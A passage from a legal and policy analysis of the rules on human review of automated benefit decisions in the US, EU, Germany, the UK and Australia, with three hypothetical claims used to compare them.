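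First-time applicants have no existing payment that could continue during an appeal, so their only protection is a fast appeal or a check before the refusal. Someone with savings might manage the three or four weeks an unemployment appeal takes, but a disability appeal that takes more than a year does little to help someone who can't work. The case for reviewing refusals in advance is therefore strongest for new applicants to programmes with slow appeals, who tend to get less legal protection than people already receiving benefits.

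The claimant also needs reasons specific enough to check. Florida's list is a good model because an ordinary person can compare each item with their own life. A claimant told only that "your income is too high" may trust the decision or give up, because they have no figures to check. If the letter says "household of three, income $4,100 a month", they can correct whatever is wrong. Software that has just used those numbers can easily include them in the letter. If an agency can't state the facts and the rule behind a refusal, it shouldn't leave the claimant to find the mistake.

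Finally, a successful appeal has to help the people who didn't appeal. If a faulty rule causes 1,000 wrong cuts a month and the first ruling takes eight months, 8,000 people will have lost money by the time the agency learns of the fault. Repaying only the person who appealed and continuing to use the rule would repeat Robodebt on a smaller scale. An agency could instead record the cause of every reversal, suspend an automated rule when several reversals are traced to it, and search its files for everyone else the rule affected. It should also publish the rulings, so that lawyers and auditors can see a pattern in cases the agency would prefer to treat as isolated.

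Few of the systems described here met all three conditions. An agency that meets them can reasonably rely on appeals for routine cuts and have its reviewers spend their time on new applications. It still needs to randomly check refusals that nobody disputes, because years of claimants losing appeals can look like proof that the agency is right, as happened in the Dutch courts.

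## What the law requires of human review

The law may require a person to take part in the original decision, even if an agency's appeals work well. The constitutional right to a hearing is one source of this duty. Other rules cover which employees may decide a claim, what testing an agency must do before it uses AI, and when a decision counts as automated. Almost none of these rules specify what a reviewer has to read or do.

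### Who may decide a SNAP case

Federal law requires states to use *merit staff* to certify SNAP households. These are public employees who are hired and promoted for their ability and protected from political pressure. *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025), a law review article, traces merit staffing to 1939, when Congress imposed it on other benefit programmes after reports of political appointees and payments weeks late. SNAP has had its own requirement since 1977. According to the Food and Nutrition Service, merit staff must conduct interviews, determine eligibility and benefit levels, and make any change to a case that may affect benefits.

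It is unclear how much of this work software may do. A study that the Food and Nutrition Service commissioned in 2023 concluded that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case, so a bot could prepare a case but not approve, refuse or change a benefit. *Evaluation as Due Process* points out that the regulation doesn't use the words "final decision". In 2025 the agency accepted bots that complete no-change reports, which leave the benefit as it was. But it also accepted the Texas bot that sends closure notices to people listed as dead, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study.

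States only have to notify the Food and Nutrition Service about simple bots like these. They need advance approval for AI, including any tool that flags cases for extra review. The state has to explain how the tool will affect access to benefits and the work of merit staff, how the state will monitor accuracy, and how it will audit the tool's individual actions when a claimant appeals. That last requirement would have helped people in Arkansas and Idaho, who couldn't find out how a formula had cut their care. But the state doesn't have to show that its staff will check the tool's output with any particular care.

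If a state breaks the staffing rule, federal officials can order it to change its practice and withhold administrative funding. Neither step restores anyone's benefits, so a household that lost them would normally still have to request a fair hearing.

The staffing rule may also loosen soon. In March 2025 the federal personnel office told states they could choose their own staffing methods where no other law dictates one, though they must still certify that they use a merit system, according to a letter from NCDHHS. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials in which staff hired outside a merit system make certification decisions. These trials would change who employs the decision-maker, and a contractor's employee with a quota might be less willing to overrule the software.

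### Medicaid and unemployment insurance

Medicaid's rules mostly govern which organisation decides eligibility. In 2013 CMS described determining eligibility as "an inherently governmental function that must be performed by governmental agencies". A state Medicaid agency can delegate the work only to another government agency with merit staff. But CMS also requires states to renew coverage from existing data where they can, and software does much of that. A government agency can therefore decide a Medicaid case without any employee reading it. Before ending someone's coverage, the state must send a notice and offer a hearing. This lets the person object, but it doesn't require a caseworker to check the decision.

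Unemployment insurance has the clearest American ban on automated decisions. Labor Department guidance from January 2021 requires merit staff to make findings of overpayment or fraud and forbids states from using automated systems to make them. If that guidance had applied in 2013, Michigan could not have used MiDAS to make these findings without staff.

For other unemployment decisions, the guidance is contradictory. The 2021 document also reserves advice on eligibility and the analysis of facts for merit staff. A strict reading would rule out chatbots that tell people whether they qualify, and perhaps AI tools that analyse a claim for an adjudicator. But a 2012 handbook from the same department allows automated decisions on some issues, such as whether a claimant was available for work, provided the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Otherwise, an adjudicator has to decide. This principle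 is sensible, but the software usually has to flag a case as ambiguous before any adjudicator sees it.

### The budget office's rules for federal agencies

Federal agencies that decide claims themselves, such as Social Security and the VA, have separate rules. OMB, the White House budget office, issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it this way to decide benefit claims, review continuing eligibility, detect fraud or impose penalties. The presumption holds whether or not a person oversees the decision, but an agency official can rebut it in writing.

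An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

- test it before use, in a way that reflects real-world outcomes;
- write an impact assessment and have someone in the agency who didn't work on the tool review it;
- monitor the tool and train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases";
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

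Nothing on the list requires a person to approve a refusal before it takes effect. An agency could let AI refuse claims and offer human review afterwards, if it considered that suitable.

An agency must stop using a high-impact tool that doesn't meet these conditions, a stronger sanction than most of the other rules carry. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a huge backlog might argue that almost any delay is such an impediment. The officer has to recertify each waiver every year, and the agency has to publish a summary of it.

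Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. They document their own compliance and report it to OMB, so outsiders can't easily check it. *New York's LOADinG Act*, a brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than in the previous year. That total doesn't show how many were high-impact or how many of those met the conditions.

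OMB leaves a larger gap by not counting software as AI if people wrote all its rules. The VA system that approves survivors' claims works from fixed rules, so the memo probably doesn't cover it, even though inspectors found defects in it. A federal agency could also copy Robodebt's averaging formula without triggering these safeguards. The memo doesn't bind states either, so it has no direct effect on the SNAP tools in Michigan and Nevada.

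### New York's repealed definition

New York has twice passed a requirement for human review of automated government decisions, and repealed it both times before it took effect. The first, in the LOADinG Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Unlike OMB's memo, it covered software that applies fixed rules.

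The act also defined meaningful review as review by people who understood the system's risks, limitations and functions, were trained to use it, and had the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. The bill that deleted this definition prints the old text in brackets (New York State Senate, 2025). Under the old text, the duty covered unemployment benefits but excluded federal programmes that the state administers, which seems to have left out SNAP and Medicaid.

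Lawmakers removed the duty in February 2025, restored part of it that December, and removed it again in February 2026 through a bill from the New York State Senate (2026). The governor and legislative leaders negotiated both repeals in private, according to the Manhattan Institute, so the reasons for them aren't in the public record.

The act's job protections survived, so until July 2028 New York agencies may not transfer duties that their employees now perform to an AI system. The Manhattan Institute argues that this blocks almost any productivity gain from AI. That seems too strong, because the definition of AI excludes basic rule-based automation, and a tool can speed up an employee's work without taking it over. The protection also helps claimants, because if a state employee decides refusals today, the agency can't give that job to AI, although the employee may still accept whatever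 the AI recommends.

### Montana, California and federal preemption

Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025) requires a human "in an appropriate responsible position" to review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights. The reviewer must be able to reject or change it. The bill's sponsor told the Flathead Beacon that a worker would have to review an AI finding that someone is ineligible for Medicaid. The wording also covers approvals. The section doesn't define a review or set a penalty for skipping one.

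A California bill, SB 1248, would have treated refusals and approvals differently. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, agencies could have used automated systems to check whether an application met minimum thresholds, but not as the sole basis for refusing a benefit unless another law expressly allowed it. LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026) records that a Senate committee held the bill in May.

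The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. H.R. 1 included a ten-year moratorium on them until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. It also excludes states' own purchase and use of AI from the proposed override, so rules like Montana's are not its main target.

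### Europe: when a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Under official guidelines, granting or refusing a social benefit is a legal effect. An agency can still automate the decision if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

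Under the guidelines, an agency can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result as a "token gesture". The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

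In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the score didn't count as a decision, neither company would have had to explain the result properly, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

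Benefit agencies that buy risk scores from vendors, or receive them from another department, are in much the same position as the bank. The court didn't say how much influence a score must have to count as "strongly" influencing a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, but many scores will have less influence. Measuring influence has the same weakness as counting overrides in Poland, because even careful reviewers will rarely depart from an accurate score.

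A second ruling, in a 2025 case about the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet, strengthened the right to an explanation. People can ask for the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Under that ruling, Idaho would have found it harder to defend its refusal to explain its care formula.

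### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A tool is exempt from this classification if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task without materially influencing the decision, and does not profile people.

The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The agency must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell people that it is using the system. Anyone harmed by a resulting decision can ask for the main elements of the decision and an explanation of the system's role in it.

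The act doesn't require a person to check every benefit claim. It does require a check of each match for some biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, so the drafters evidently could have written a similar duty for benefits.

The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make most existing systems comply, unless a significant redesign brings the deadline forward. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

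### Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia

Germany allows full automation of routine benefit decisions, including refusals. Under section 31a of Book X of its social code, software may issue a decision alone if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must consider relevant facts the claimant supplies that the automated process would miss. If a man adds a note to his form explaining that last month's income was a one-off payment, the agency must consider the note even if the form had no box for it. He can challenge a decision that ignores it.

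This rule is stricter than it first appears, because the agency normally has to hear from people before it takes away a benefit they already receive. It is still looser than Germany's general administrative law, which allows full automation only if a specific law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. The weak point is again the sorting, because an automated process usually relies on software to detect the note.

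The UK inherited the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its general restriction on automated decisions with a duty to provide safeguards. The agency must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data in disability benefit claims. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for operating it.

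Under the 2025 act, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, an agency has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The act gives no further guidance on what makes involvement meaningful, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts.

Australia's social security law also lets computer programs make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. The royal commission into Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and independent experts able to examine the algorithms. The government began consulting on such a framework in November 2024. Under a narrower reform that takes effect on December 10, 2026, agencies' privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially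 help to make. Such a description might have led someone outside the department to question Robodebt's averaging sooner, but it would not have made the averaging lawful.

### Three claims under these rules

Suppose an agency uses the same AI tool on three people's claims. The tool approves Ana's claim overnight, and no employee looks at it. It recommends refusing Ben's because it has counted one wage twice, and a caseworker confirms the refusal after ten seconds. It flags a mismatch in Carla's wages, and the system automatically sends her a letter demanding pay stubs. When none arrive, a caseworker closes her claim.

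| Rule | Ana: automatic approval | Ben: refusal confirmed in ten seconds | Carla: flag, letter, closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP staffing and AI approval | Probably not allowed | Allowed if merit staff confirm it and the tool has approval | The tool needs approval, each letter doesn't |
| Medicaid | Allowed, and often required at renewal | Allowed, with notice and a hearing | Allowed, if the state really needs the documents |
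| OMB memo (federal agencies) | Testing and oversight required | Testing and "suitable" oversight required | Depends on whether the flag is "a principal basis" |
| Montana | A person must review it | A person must review it, to no set standard | Unclear |
| GDPR | Allowed if a law authorises it | Probably counts as automated | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk if the tool profiles people |
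| Germany | Allowed if routine | Allowed if routine, even without the caseworker | Written warning and a deadline first |
| UK | Allowed with safeguards | Probably counts as automated, so safeguards apply | Safeguards unlikely to cover the letter |
| Australia | Allowed, with disclosure | Allowed, with disclosure | Allowed, probably with disclosure |

**Ana's approval** is the easiest case to defend, but it is also the one on which the rules differ most. If she is applying for SNAP, merit staff have to interview her, so the agency can't leave everything to software. If she is renewing Medicaid and the state already has enough data, it would break the rules by insisting on contacting her. Montana's law, read literally, requires an employee to review her approval, although the earlier calculations suggest that the employee's time would do more good on refusals.

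A law that covers only refusals can exclude underpayments. If the software left out Ana's rent and paid her too little, an agency covered by California's bill could have argued that the underpayment was not an adverse decision "such as denial of a benefit".

Ben's refusal meets the American staffing rules, and a state that handled every case this way could truthfully report that merit staff had decided them all. This would take very little staff time. Confirming all of Michigan's SNAP refusals in 2025, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 720 hours, less than half of one employee's year.

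In Europe, the same ten-second review would probably not count as human involvement, but that might not help Ben. In Germany, the refusal could still be lawful because routine cases don't need an official, and he would have to object and point out the double-counted wage. In the UK, he could ask for a person to review the refusal. In an EU country with no law authorising the automation, the refusal would breach Article 22, and he could complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

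The claimant would first have to find out that the review took ten seconds. The notice will presumably carry an official's name or the agency's, and only the agency has the computer log of the review. In the MiDAS case, such a log came out in a lawsuit, but few claimants sue.

The rules are weakest in the case of Carla's closure. A caseworker made the final decision, which was correct given the missing documents. If the flag was wrong, perhaps because the tool confused two employers with similar names, the harm began with a letter that most of these rules don't treat as a decision. A federal agency could argue that the missing pay stubs, not the AI's output, were the basis for closing her claim. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a benefits process without being a principal basis for the result. The argument would be weaker if the agency used the flag to detect fraud, because fraud detection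 is on OMB's list.

Carla could argue that the SCHUFA ruling should extend to her case. If the agency sends a letter after every flag and closes every claim when the person doesn't reply, the flag largely determines what happens to people who don't answer. But Carla could have prevented the closure by replying, whereas the woman in the SCHUFA case had no similar way to avoid the effect of her score. It is hard to predict which view a court would take.

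Germany handles this better under its ordinary paperwork rules. An agency may refuse or withdraw a benefit for failure to cooperate only after warning the person in writing of that consequence and giving them a reasonable deadline. Even then, refusal or withdrawal is discretionary, and the agency can pay the benefit retrospectively if the person later supplies the documents. These rules protect Carla whether a person, an AI tool or a fixed rule prompted the request for pay stubs, but they don't require anyone to check the flag before the request is sent.

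### What counts as meaningful

New York's repealed definition is the most detailed of the American ones, but Ben's caseworker could meet it and still accept the tool's result after ten seconds. The definition described the reviewer's qualifications, such as training, knowledge of the tool's limitations and full authority to overrule it. The AI Act's oversight duty also largely describes qualifications. Only the European guidelines address what the reviewer looks at, and their phrase "all the relevant data" could mean either the original pay stubs or the software's summary of them.

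A minimum review time would be easy to enforce but not very useful. A caseworker can confirm in ten seconds that someone has submitted the same application twice, but may need more than ten minutes to discover that a wage belongs to somebody else. They can also leave a file open without reading it.

A legal standard could instead be based on how many of the software's mistakes reviewers catch, which an agency could measure with planted errors or an independent audit. OMB's memo comes closest, since it requires agencies to run tests that reflect real-world outcomes and to assess the staff who operate the tool. But an agency could meet both requirements without learning whether a caseworker like Ben's would notice the double-counted wage.
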